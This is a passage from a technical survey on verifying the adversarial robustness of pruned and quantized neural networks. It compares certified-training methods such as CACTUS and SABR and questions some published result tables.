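Later work on incremental verification reuses the search rather than the bounds. Branch-and-bound spends much of its time deciding which unstable neurons to split. A compressed network often needs nearly the same splits, so the verifier can start from the old list of cases and recompute the bound for each with the new weights. In the example, the old proof split on whether h₂ is on. For the rounded network, the same two cases each give a lowest margin of 0.26, which is exact. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports an average speedup of 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

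Both methods give ordinary certificates, because they recheck every step that depends on the changed weights. A bad template or a poor list of splits slows verification but does not make the result unsound. Both methods save less time as the networks diverge, so the savings should be largest for quantized and lightly pruned versions. Retraining after pruning can change which neurons are unstable, which leaves little to reuse. Images that timed out on the full network have no finished proof to reuse, and they account for much of the verification time at small radii.

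### Statistical guarantees

When all of these approaches fail or take too long, we can use a weaker guarantee. SimCert bounds how often a compressed network's outputs stay close to those of the original. Li and colleagues argue that a worst-case requirement is often too strict, because a single bad point can disqualify a useful compressed network, however rare such points are.

Their definition requires the two networks' outputs to differ by at most a tolerance ε on at least a share γ of the input region, measured by volume. This ε limits the outputs and is unrelated to the perturbation radius. Their certified radius is the radius of the largest box around an input in which the definition holds, so it measures agreement between the two networks, not correct classification.

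SimCert first uses the layer-by-layer method described above to find linear functions of the input that are lower and upper bounds on the difference. It then applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of values. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is small when compression changes little.

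The paper illustrates the gain with a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees agreement for at least 13.9% of the values of x, and Bernstein's for at least 23.6%. A direct calculation from the two lines gives 78%, because the upper line never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.56. The inequalities are useful only when there are too many input variables to calculate the share directly. They are also less loose with hundreds of independent pixels, because large deviations become rare.

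A high share does not protect against an attacker, who can look for the remaining inputs. The two-neuron network without the weight 0.5 has an exact certified radius of 0.05. At a radius of 0.052, it still answers correctly on 98% of the box around (1, 1), but an attacker who moves both inputs down by the full 0.052 gets the wrong class. Statistical similarity suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, if the assumed distribution matches the real one. If the tolerance holds on the whole region, it is a worst-case τ and we can use margin transfer.

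*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) is further from robustness. It uses "certificate" for a proven guarantee on the expected loss on new data or on the preservation of declared behaviour. It considers complete implementations, including the weights, the scale factors, and the rounding rules for the signals and for the cache in which a language model keeps results for earlier text. Two implementations with identical weights can compute different functions if their rounding rules differ.

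Eamaz and Soltanalian's central idea is to group implementations that have the same loss on every declared input. Standard bounds on the loss on new data include a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to specify one implementation. Their bound instead uses the number of bits needed to specify the group, which is smaller. In a toy task with nine binary weights and two signal formats, there are 1,024 implementations, so specifying one takes 10 bits. Specifying a group of three that behave identically on all 125 possible inputs takes 8.415 bits. With ternary weights, the number of bits falls from 15.265 to 11.943.

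For real language models, they use the margins on the declared inputs to find output-layer weights that can be set to zero or have their sign flipped. Every permitted combination of these edits preserves all the declared predictions. This resembles margin transfer, except that the guarantee covers only the declared inputs, not a box around each one. A perturbed input is therefore covered only if it was also declared.

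Testing on fresh text gives a statistical check on inputs outside the list. If there is no disagreement on n independent samples, the disagreement rate is at most 1 − η^(1/n), except with probability η. With η = 5%, 300 samples limit the rate to 1%. The guarantee holds only for text from the same source as the samples, so it does not cover an adversary's text. It can help someone choose a cache format or remove weights without changing ordinary behaviour, but it should not appear in a comparison of certified accuracies.

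### Real arithmetic and the arithmetic of the device

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network computes with floating-point numbers or integers, so a correct proof may not hold for the program that runs. Szász and colleagues prove that soundness for the theoretical network does not guarantee soundness for the deployed one, and they know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary from run to run. They also constructed networks that could mislead every verifier they tested. Ordinary networks should rarely behave so differently in exact and deployed arithmetic, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot rule this out.

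Rounding error in the verifier is easy to confuse with rounding error on the device that runs the network. Verifiers usually compute their bounds in floating point. Using higher precision or rounding the bounds outward makes the results for the ideal network more reliable, but doesn't change the rounding on the device. Guarding against the verifier's rounding error can also mean giving up speed. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for it only on CPUs, but its 2026 competition entry used a GPU to run faster.

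VNN-COMP faced a related problem in judging counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted inputs slightly outside the specified range, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the specified range, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard library. If the outputs miss the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the reference program's rounding.

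For floating-point deployment, we can treat the device's rounding as one more change to the network and apply margin transfer. If the device's scores differ from the exact ones by at most τ throughout the box, a proven margin above 2τ is enough. Murray's certifier, which certified no inputs in fp16, shows how hard it is to prove τ. Measuring the difference between 16-bit and 64-bit scores on test images can warn of a problem, but it doesn't give a bound. Running the network in 32 bits with fp16 weights avoids most of this problem but is somewhat slower.

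Integer networks are harder to verify, but it is easier to specify exactly what they compute. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum overflows, so processors that follow the same rounding rules compute the same function. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers and has a bounded rounding error, as a possible way to get proofs that hold in deployment. The verifier must model the rounding mode, the clamping range and the bit width of the sums exactly as the device implements them. If any of these is wrong, the certificate is valid for a different network from the one deployed.

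Whichever arithmetic the device uses, the engineer should run the verifier on weights read back from the deployed file and store the result with a checksum of that file. The record should also state the perturbation radius, the verifier's version and time limit, the arithmetic it assumed, and the device's software and processor. A later update to the library that runs the network can change the order of additions or the rounding without changing the weights, so the engineer must then check again whether the proof still applies.

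## Testing a network on compression it was not trained for

Engineers who train a network often don't control how others will compress it. A supplier may update its rounding software, or a new device may have less memory than planned. A verifier can still check the resulting weights, but it may certify far fewer images than the original tests suggested. Simulating quantization during training makes a network depend heavily on the target bit width and the exact rounding method, as Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Quantization*.

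A claim that a method generalizes can refer to several changes. The deployed network may keep fewer weights or bits than any network used in training, the engineer may use a different rule to choose which weights to remove, or the compression may be of a different type, such as quantizing a network trained for pruning. All of these can be tested on one set of trained weights, but testing whether the method works on other architectures and datasets requires training a new network for each.

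### More sparsity than in training

CACTUS trains with pruned copies at 25% to 75% sparsity. Xu and Singh also pruned its CIFAR-10 networks to 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity without retraining. These networks keep 10%, 5% and 1% of their weights, while the copies used in training keep at least 25%. The table gives standard and certified accuracy in percent.

| Sparsity | SABR, 8/255 | CACTUS, 8/255 | SABR, 2/255 | CACTUS, 2/255 |
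|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32.45 / 18.67 | 38.21 / 22.34 | 45.32 / 32.45 | 48.67 / 35.23 |
| 95% | 25.67 / 12.89 | 31.45 / 16.78 | 38.45 / 26.78 | 42.34 / 29.56 |
| 99% | 15.23 / 5.67 | 19.87 / 8.45 | 24.56 / 15.67 | 28.34 / 18.45 |

CACTUS appears to keep a lead of about 3 to 4 points in certified accuracy far outside its training range, but the absolute figures are poor. At 99% sparsity and 8/255, both networks have a certified accuracy below 10%. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label would reach 10%, because it is right on a tenth of the images and its output never changes.

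Retraining after pruning gives much better results at these sparsities. At 2/255, HYDRA's large network kept 39.4% certified accuracy with 99% of its weights removed, against 18.45% for CACTUS, even though HYDRA's network started with only a seventh as many weights and was certified with the weaker IBP verifier. The older method in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, which also retrains, kept 85% of its verifiable accuracy at a tenth of the size, while CACTUS keeps 64% at 8/255 and 57% at 2/255. The device therefore loses a lot of certified accuracy by switching to these sizes without new weights.

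The figures also need checking. The certified gain is exactly 2.78 points in four of the six comparisons. SABR's result at 90% sparsity and 8/255 (32.45% standard, 18.67% certified) is also listed for an unpruned SABR network on TinyImageNet, a different dataset with 200 classes. All 24 accuracies in the table end in two digits that differ by one, such as 45, 67 or 21. Only 18 of the 100 possible endings have this form, so chance would produce 24 out of 24 less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts. In the main pruning results for CIFAR-10, such endings occur 12 times in 64, about as often as expected.

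Placeholder values left in a preprint would explain the pattern, but the paper doesn't confirm or rule this out. The table is not usable evidence for high sparsity until someone publishes the raw results or repeats the experiment.

Other studies that vary the level of compression measure ordinary accuracy or resistance to attacks. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a penalty that favours compressible weights helped an adversarially trained ResNet-18 keep its accuracy as filter pruning got heavier. The network trained with the penalty was never more accurate than the unpruned network trained without it.

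*Symmetry Regularization and Saturating Nonlinearity for Robust Quantization* (2022) reported large accuracy losses when a network trained for one bit width ran at another. Its regularization method kept accuracy stable at four bits or more. Lechner and colleagues tested QA-IBP networks only in the format they were trained for, so their behaviour at other bit widths is unknown.

### From pruning to quantization and back

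The best test of transfer between types of compression uses CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Xu and Singh compared networks trained for pruning, for quantization with AWP, and for both. The SABR column below comes from their main results. For SABR, pruning removed individual weights from each layer.

| | SABR | Trained for pruning | Trained for quantization | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.97 / 34.76 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 50.11 / 31.87 |
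| Pruned to 70% | 49.96 / 31.73 | 51.94 / 32.46 | 45.62 / 27.94 | 48.63 / 31.20 |
| Rounded to int8 | 42.18 / 1.12 | 38.16 / 21.64 | 49.16 / 28.81 | 42.62 / 27.51 |

Each network has lower certified accuracy than the other under the type of compression it was not trained for. The network trained for quantization is 4.5 percentage points lower after pruning, and the network trained for pruning is 7.2 points lower under int8 quantization.

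Transfer to pruning looks worse in the SABR column, where the network trained for quantization certifies 3.8 percentage points fewer images at 70% sparsity than a SABR network with no preparation for compression. The gap is about four standard errors if the spread between seeds is similar to that of the other networks at this sparsity. An engineer who trains with AWP and later decides to prune may therefore get lower certified accuracy than with ordinary certified training.

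Transfer in the other direction looks impressive, since the network trained for pruning certifies 20.5 points more than the SABR network under int8, although its training included no rounding. Rounding also prunes, because it sets any weight smaller than half a step to zero, but this can't explain why the SABR network loses 34 points under int8, since it loses only 3.4 when the smallest 70% of its weights are removed. As suspected earlier, the int8 conversion may have damaged more than the last digits of the weights, and training for pruning may have protected the network against some of that damage.

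A network trained for both pruning and quantization comes within 1.3 points of the better specialist's certified accuracy in each case, a gap close to the spread between seeds. But its standard accuracy under int8 is 6.5 points below the quantization specialist's. At 70% sparsity, it also certifies slightly fewer images than SABR, so its advantage over SABR depends entirely on the doubtful int8 baseline. Xu and Singh attribute the losses to the difficulty of optimizing for pruning, quantization, accuracy and robustness together.

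The certified training papers in this section do not report results for a network that is both pruned and quantized, though this combination is common and people who need certified compression are likely to want it. In *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026), pruning half of a ResNet-18 reduced its file from 42.65 to 26.97 megabytes but did not make it faster. Pruning, quantizing and then distilling it reduced the file to 6.74 megabytes and the time per image from 2.45 to 1.00 milliseconds.

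A network that passes separate tests of pruning and rounding can still fail when we apply both. At the input (1, 1), the two-neuron network has a margin of 0.1 after we prune the weight 0.5, and a margin of 0.5 after we round the weights to multiples of 0.6, so either compressed network gives the right answer. If we prune the weight and then round the others, only 1.8·x₁ remains in h₁, and the margin is 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.1, so the answer is wrong.

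Xu and Singh do not say whether their joint training perturbs the pruned copy's weights or only the full network's. The training would include something like this combination only if it perturbs the pruned copy.

### Which compressions a weight box covers

The theorem behind AWP uses only one property of rounding, that it moves no weight by more than η, so it holds for any compression with this property. To see whether a box of radius η covers a compression method, we therefore need to know only how far the method can move a single weight. For rounding to the nearest value, the limit is half a step. The limits for other methods are:

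- Magnitude pruning with threshold t sets weights between −t and t to zero and leaves the others alone, so it moves no weight by more than t.
- Weight sharing, which replaces a group of similar weights with one value, moves a weight by its distance from that value.
- Pruning followed by rounding to the nearest multiple of q moves a weight by at most the larger of t and q/2, because a pruned weight stays at zero.

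The weight changes vary greatly in size. Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the quantization grid runs from −4σ to 4σ. If we ignore the few weights outside the grid, the largest changes are as follows.

| Compression | Largest weight change |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.016σ |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.27σ |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.57σ |
| Pruning to 50% sparsity | 0.67σ |
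| Pruning to 70% sparsity | 1.04σ |
| Pruning to 90% sparsity | 1.64σ |
| Pruning to 99% sparsity | 2.58σ |

The box needed to cover 70% sparsity is 66 times wider than the one needed for int8 rounding. Training against such a wide box may be difficult. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks for noisy analog hardware, reports that gradients vanish in sharpness-aware minimization when the weight perturbation is large. Varying the perturbation strength during training reduced the problem.

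A box that wide also includes changes far worse than pruning. In the two-neuron network, pruning the weight 0.5 gives an IBP bound of −0.3 on the margin at ε = 0.1. A box of radius 0.5 includes this change, but it also lets the other three weights move by 0.5 in harmful directions, which lowers the bound over the whole box to −1.75.

Giving each weight its own range avoids much of this waste. With a range for the weight 0.5 alone, the bound stays at −0.3. Eamaz and Soltanalian use a similar idea for language models, because one sensitive weight can rule out an entire ball of changes even though most weights tolerate large ones. In one experiment, 76.61% of the sign flips remained certified in all five cache formats they tested.

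Removing whole filters can move weights much further than magnitude pruning does, because a filter with a small ℓ₂ norm can still contain a fairly large weight. If a filter has n weights and norm r, its largest weight is between r/√n and r. Most convolutional filters in the second half of CNN7 have 1,152 weights, so these bounds differ by a factor of about 34. In the two-neuron network, unit h₂ has the smaller norm, but removing it requires a box of radius 1, twice the radius needed for pruning the smallest weight.

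The experiment on transfer to pruning tests this theory. With PyTorch's default initialization, every convolutional and fully connected weight in CNN7 starts below 0.2 in absolute value on CIFAR-10. Unless training greatly enlarged the weights, pruning 70% of them in each layer moved none by more than the η of 0.25 that Xu and Singh used. A network that had learned to withstand every change within that box should have lost little accuracy. Xu and Singh's network lost 4.7 points of certified accuracy, more than the 3.4 that SABR's lost. This is further evidence that the search for Δ found changes much milder than the worst ones, or that the η in the code means something else. So the result doesn't show that a network well trained on a weight box would fail to withstand pruning.

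Outside certification, there is evidence that training a network against weight changes helps it withstand compression it was not trained for. In *Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022), BERT-family language models trained with sharpness-aware minimization compressed better under magnitude pruning, structured pruning and post-training quantization. The study measured accuracy on ordinary language tasks, so the benefit may not extend to certificates.

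### Other architectures and datasets

Xu and Singh also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Complete verification doesn't scale well to these networks, so they used α-CROWN, which optimizes linear bounds but does not split unstable neurons.

| | Compression | SABR | CACTUS | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% pruned | 45.32 / 28.76 | 48.65 / 31.24 | 2.48 |
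| | 70% pruned | 42.18 / 25.63 | 46.89 / 29.87 | 4.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | fp16 | 62.45 / 45.32 | 65.78 / 48.67 | 3.35 |
| | int8 | 58.67 / 41.23 | 62.34 / 44.78 | 3.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 4/255 | None | 32.45 / 18.67 | 31.78 / 18.23 | −0.44 |
| | 50% pruned | 28.67 / 15.34 | 31.23 / 17.45 | 2.11 |
| | 70% pruned | 25.45 / 12.78 | 28.67 / 15.23 | 2.45 |
| | int8 | 29.34 / 16.45 | 30.78 / 17.34 | 0.89 |

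The pattern of consecutive final digits also appears here, in 29 of the 32 accuracies, so the same caution applies. The CIFAR-10 results don't include an uncompressed network, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost to compression. They also cover only one type of compression at each radius.

If the figures are real, the large gains under int8 do not carry over to ResNet-18 or TinyImageNet. At radius 2/255 under int8, CACTUS beat SABR by 40.5 points of certified accuracy on CNN7 but by 3.55 points on ResNet-18. The gain shrinks mostly because SABR certifies 41.23% of the images on ResNet-18, against 17.86% on CNN7. The change of architecture could affect how well a network survives rounding, but a difference in the int8 conversion would also explain SABR's higher result. On TinyImageNet, the int8 gain is less than one point.

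The comparison is also uncertain because the verifier, α-CROWN, is incomplete. It certifies fewer of the robust images than α,β-CROWN does, and the number it misses may differ between the two networks. If CACTUS training leaves fewer unstable neurons, some of its gain will come from easier verification and would shrink with a complete verifier. Attacking the same images would help show how much a stronger verifier could raise each network's certified accuracy.

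### What nobody has tested

Data-dependent rounding is an important gap in the testing, because people often use it to compress language models. Xu and Singh cite one such method, GPTQ, but did not test it. GPTQ can compress the weights of language models to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. It rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. Suppose two weights of 0.85 always receive the same input, and the step is 0.6. Ordinary rounding turns both into 0.6, so their sum falls from 1.7 to 1.2. A compensating method rounds one weight to 0.6, adds the missing 0.25 to the other, and rounds the resulting 1.10 to 1.2. The sum is now 1.8, much closer to the original, but the second weight has moved by 0.35, which breaks the half-step bound of 0.3. The layer's output is more accurate on typical data, but an attacker can look for inputs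 on which the errors don't cancel.

CACTUS is also untested on formats below eight bits. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, four-bit rounding moves them by at most 0.067, well within the nominal η of 0.25. Staying within η would guarantee little if the loss over the box were high. In *ODG-Q* (2022), the benefit of robust training against attacks grew as the precision dropped from 32 to 4 bits, then shrank from 4 bits to 1. *ODG-Q* attributes the decline to the limited capacity of such low-precision networks.

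CACTUS has no results with rounded signals, and a weight box doesn't cover the error from rounding them. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) bounds the change in a network's outputs using separate terms for weight error and signal error. The bound adds up both errors over all layers, each multiplied by how much the later layers can amplify it.

Fine-tuning after pruning is also untested with CACTUS, though HYDRA and the method in *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* rely on retraining. A few epochs of fine-tuning might recover much of the loss at 90% sparsity, but the device would then have to store the new weights separately.

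In principle, a weight box can also cover retraining. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses IBP with interval weights to bound the loss of every network that training could have produced if up to k training examples had been different. The same calculation would cover a fine-tuned network if its weights stayed inside the box, but ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee that they will.

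### A test matrix with held-out schemes

The matrix below is for a network trained with global unstructured pruning from 25% to 75% and with int8 weights. The reference schemes resemble those used in training. The held-out schemes are a valid test only if the engineer has not used them to choose any setting. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) follows a similar plan to test robustness to natural image corruptions, applying quantization, pruning and weight sharing alone and in combination.

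| What changes | Reference | Held out | Largest weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Global unstructured, 50% and 70% | 85%, 90%, 95% | The threshold t |
| Pruning rule | Global unstructured, 70% | Per-layer unstructured; whole filters by ℓ₂ norm; gradient-based scores | The largest weight removed |
| Weight format | int8, rounded to nearest | int8 rounded down; 6 bits; 4 bits; GPTQ | One step for rounding down, half a step at 6 and 4 bits, no fixed limit for GPTQ |
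| Signals | Full precision | int8 weights and signals | Outside any weight box |
| Both types | 70% pruned, or int8 | 70% pruned, then int8 or 4 bits | The larger of t and half a step |
| Later training | None | Ten epochs after 90% pruning, with an ordinary or a certified loss | Measured afterwards |

A test on unfamiliar compression needs results on the compression used in training for comparison. Xu and Singh tested CACTUS on two pruning rules that were not used in its training, but they left out the global unstructured rule that was, so we can't tell how much the change of rule hurt performance.

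1. Write down every scheme before training. For quantized networks, a bit width is not enough. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) makes the point that "4-bit network" does not specify how a network runs, and lists what else affects the result: the formats of weights and signals, the width of the sums, the rescaling, the rounding, and whether numbers that are too large saturate or wrap around.

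2. Train at least five seeds of the new method and of plain SABR. The researchers behind the 2022 pruning study used five because their certified training gave unstable results.

3. Compress both networks in exactly the same way, and record the largest weight change in every layer. If it is below η and certified accuracy still collapses, the training did not protect the box it was supposed to protect.

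4. Verify the same 1,000 test images for every scheme with a complete verifier, and run an attack on the images that time out. An attack alone can mislead, since *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) found that quantization can hide the gradients that attacks follow and give a false sense of security.

5. For any held-out scheme that might go into production, also train a specialist for that scheme. The difference between the new method and SABR is the benefit of the training, and the difference between the specialist and the new method is the cost of not having planned for the scheme.

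6. Compare every result with the certified accuracy of a network that always gives the same answer, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

The matrix has 18 schemes, including the references, so testing two methods with five seeds each takes 180 verification runs. At the timeout rates and 1,000-second limit of Kaulen's runs on his narrower CIFAR-10 networks, the timeouts alone would take one machine about four weeks at 8/255 and almost five months at 2/255. Someone with less computing time can start at 8/255 with three schemes: 70% pruning followed by int8; int8 weights and signals; and 90% pruning.

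## Costs in accuracy, certified radius and training time

A network can pass every test in the matrix and still be a poor choice if its training reduces accuracy or certified radius too much, or takes too long. Most of the accuracy lost in a certified compressed network is due to certification and would be lost even without compression. Preparing the network for compression reduces accuracy by a smaller amount.

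### The price of certification

*CTBENCH* is the best source on the accuracy lost to certified training because it tuned six certified training methods and two forms of adversarial training on the same architecture, CNN7. It used the MN-BaB verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives standard accuracy first, followed by accuracy under attack for PGD training and certified accuracy for SABR and MTL-IBP. The SABR and MTL-IBP figures are means over three seeds.

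| | Ordinary training | PGD training | SABR, tuned | MTL-IBP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.15 / 98.42 | 99.16 / 98.31 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 98.69 / 93.64 | 98.75 / 93.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 77.82 / 63.62 | 78.91 / 64.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 52.51 / 34.97 | 53.72 / 35.23 |

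SABR lowers standard accuracy by less than one point on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it lowers it by 13.5 points at 2/255 and by 38.8 points at 8/255. Adversarial training accounts for 12.6 of those 38.8 points, and making the robustness provable accounts for the other 26.2. The PGD network withstands attack on about as many images as SABR certifies, but the verifier could not certify the PGD network on any of the first ten images within the time limit.

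Certified training loses more accuracy at larger radii because the network has to keep IBP's bounds tighter, which restricts its weights. *CTBENCH* measured tightness as the ratio of the narrowest possible output range to the range that IBP computes. The best networks had ratios near zero at small radii and much higher ratios at large radii. SABR's best settings follow the same pattern, with a small box that has 10% of the training radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255, where the method is much closer to plain IBP.

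Learning from an adversarially trained network may reduce the accuracy lost to certified training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses a teacher with the same architecture as the certified network. The certified network learns to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer, both at an adversarial example and at the ends of the ranges that IBP computes. The paper claims significantly better combinations of standard and certified accuracy than the same certified losses achieve alone. An engineer could add this term to the loss of each network in a CACTUS set, but whether the improvement would survive compression is an open question.

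### Was the SABR baseline in the CACTUS paper at full strength?

The certified accuracy that Xu and Singh report for uncompressed SABR networks is close to the tuned mean. It is 0.20 points lower on MNIST at ε = 0.1, 0.24 lower at ε = 0.3, and 0.79 lower on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 0.16 higher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Using MTL-IBP instead would raise the target at 2/255 by only another 0.4 points, so a stronger uncompressed baseline would change the comparison little.

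It is less clear whether the SABR network that Xu and Singh compressed was equally strong. Besides the 8/255 result discussed earlier, both MNIST results exactly match the figures that Müller and colleagues published, and the 2/255 result differs by at most 0.03 points. Xu and Singh's training recipe was quite different from the tuned one in *CTBENCH*. They trained for 100 epochs, while *CTBENCH* used 240 at 8/255 and 160 at 2/255. *CTBENCH* also raised ε gradually over the first half of training on CIFAR-10, a step that Xu and Singh don't mention.

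Two other settings could have worsened the results of both SABR and CACTUS. At 8/255 the tuned networks used only the robust loss once training was under way, whereas Xu and Singh kept a mixture with the ordinary loss. Xu and Singh also ran PGD with batch normalization in evaluation mode, which uses running averages instead of the current batch's statistics. *CTBENCH* lists this mismatch as a common fault that interferes with training on a mixture of losses. If the SABR network that Xu and Singh compressed was weaker than the one in their table, the drops in accuracy they attribute to compression are too large.

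### The added price of preparing for compression

The full network also loses accuracy because its training had to protect the compressed versions too. The table gives standard and certified accuracy from Xu and Singh for CNN7 without compression.

| | SABR | CACTUS, for pruning | CACTUS, for quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 99.15 / 97.98 | 99.15 / 98.16 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 98.67 / 93.21 | 98.14 / 92.89 |
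| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 78.29 / 61.90 | 75.78 / 60.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.97 / 34.76 | 51.27 / 32.65 |

Training for pruning lowers certified accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points. At 8/255 the loss is 0.37 points, half its standard error, so it may be zero. Training for quantization lowers certified accuracy by at most half a point on MNIST, but by 2.1 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. At 2/255 it also lowers standard accuracy by 3.4 points. These losses are small compared with the accuracy lost to certification itself.

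The loss of accuracy depends on how much compression the training has to cover. At 8/255, raising η from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the loss of certified accuracy from 2.5 to 6.6 points, and η = 1 increases it to 19.7. Training for pruning and quantization together lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, slightly more than the sum of the losses from training for each separately. For pruning, larger network sets steadily lowered the full network's standard accuracy, from 51.97% with two networks to 50.89% with seven, but certified accuracy showed no trend.

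QA-IBP appears to lose far more certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Before quantization, its certified accuracy is 4.6 points lower than SABR's at 2/255 and 12.6 points lower at 8/255, but much of this gap probably comes from the weak reproduction discussed earlier.

### Training time

On one A100 graphics processor, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Xu and Singh report these training times:

| | Minutes | Increase over SABR |
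|---|---|---|
| SABR | 296 | – |
| QA-IBP | 312 | 5% |
| CACTUS, for quantization | 365 | 23% |
| CACTUS, for pruning | 416 | 41% |

The reported overhead of CACTUS is 40% to 140%. The overhead for quantization is below that range, while the largest pruning set, with five fixed levels, takes 280% longer than SABR. Training a set of two networks takes less than twice as long as training one, even though each network needs its own attack and its own interval bounds. This suggests that part of each batch's time doesn't depend on the number of networks.

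Certification usually takes longer than the extra training. *CTBENCH* reports 11.4 hours to train a SABR network at 8/255 and 18 hours to certify it on an older processor, an RTX 2080 Ti. At 2/255, on a different processor, training took 6.7 hours and certification took 44. An engineer has to certify every compressed version however it was trained, so two more hours of training rarely determine the choice of training method.

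Tuning can matter more for training time. The search space in *CTBENCH* includes six strengths for the penalty on large weights and four mixtures of the losses. Trying all 24 combinations for SABR at 8/255 would take about 11 days on the RTX 2080 Ti. *CTBENCH* narrowed the search by judgement, but every new setting, such as η, multiplies the number of combinations.

### Why accuracy at one ε hides the loss of radius

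None of these figures measures how much compression reduces the certified radius. Suppose we test at a radius of 8 brightness steps. One image's certified radius drops from 8.2 to 7.9 steps, and another's drops from 8.2 to 0.5. They each count as one lost certificate. A third image's radius drops from 20 to 8.1, which doesn't count as a loss, although its radius shrank the most.

The two-neuron network also shows that a test at a single ε can miss a drop in certified radius. At the input (1, 1), rounding its weights to multiples of 0.6 reduces the exact certified radius from 0.24 to 0.208. Tests at ε = 0.1, where both networks are robust, and at ε = 0.3, where neither is, show no change. A test at ε = 0.22 shows the loss of the certificate.

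Xu and Singh test on each dataset at two radii but train a separate network for each radius, so we can't join their results into a curve of certified accuracy against radius for one network. A curve covering all radii would be enough to compute a network's average certified radius, which equals the area under the curve if misclassified inputs count as zero.

The original QA-IBP experiments allow a rough estimate of the average certified radius, because Lechner and colleagues tested the same eight-bit network at one and at four brightness steps. On Fashion-MNIST, 80.0% of images were certified at one step and 59.8% at four. The shares at two and three steps must lie between these values, so the average radius is between 2.6 and 3.0 steps if we count any radius above four as four. They did not publish the same figures for an unquantized counterpart, so we can't tell how quantization affected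 the results.

### Measuring the radius by bisection

Bisection finds an input's certified radius by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It works because a certificate at one ε also holds at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε is still a counterexample at every larger ε.

1. Run the network on the unperturbed input. If the answer is wrong, record a radius of zero and mark the input as misclassified.
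2. Set the lower end of the range to 0 and the upper end to the largest radius of interest, such as 16 brightness steps. Run an attack, and if it finds an adversarial example, lower the upper end to that example's distance from the input.
3. Run the verifier at the midpoint. A proof raises the lower end to the midpoint. A counterexample lowers the upper end to its own distance, which may be less than the midpoint.
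4. If the verifier times out, continue the search below the midpoint, but keep the smallest distance of any adversarial example as a separate record.
5. Stop when the range is no wider than a quarter of a brightness step, which takes at most six verifier runs from 16 steps. The lower end is the certified radius.
6. Repeat the search on the compressed network with the same images, verifier and time limit, and record the change for each image.

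For the two-neuron network at (1, 1), the search with IBP as the verifier starts with a range of 0 to 0.4. It tries 0.2 (no proof), 0.1 (proof), 0.15 (no proof), 0.125 (proof) and 0.1375 (no proof). These five runs show that IBP's limit lies between 0.125 and 0.1375. The exact limit is 0.133. With an exact verifier, the same search puts the limit between 0.2375 and 0.25.

If the device's inputs are whole brightness steps, the radii are too, and four runs are enough to find any radius from 0 to 15.

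Certification time depends mostly on timeouts. *CTBENCH* reports an average of 6.5 seconds per image to certify SABR at 8/255, so six runs on each of 1,000 images would take about 11 hours per network. The actual time will be higher because each search ends near the largest radius that can be certified for the image, where proofs are hardest. If every run reached a time limit of 1,000 seconds, the search would take 69 days. A 60-second limit reduces this worst case to about four days but gives somewhat smaller certified radii. IBP is fast enough to narrow the search range before the complete verifier starts.

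The results should include the mean and median change in radius and the share of images that lose more than half their radius. A few easy images can dominate the mean. If one image's radius rises from 0.24 to 0.30 while another's falls from 0.02 to zero, the mean rises from 0.13 to 0.15 even though the second image is no longer certified. Images whose searches timed out need their own category, because a gap between the certified radius and the nearest adversarial example may be due to a weak verifier.

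### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, produces a radius for every certified input without a search. *MACER* (2020), a method that trains a network to have large certified radii, uses Gaussian noise and calls the classifier that takes the vote the smoothed classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The certified radius is

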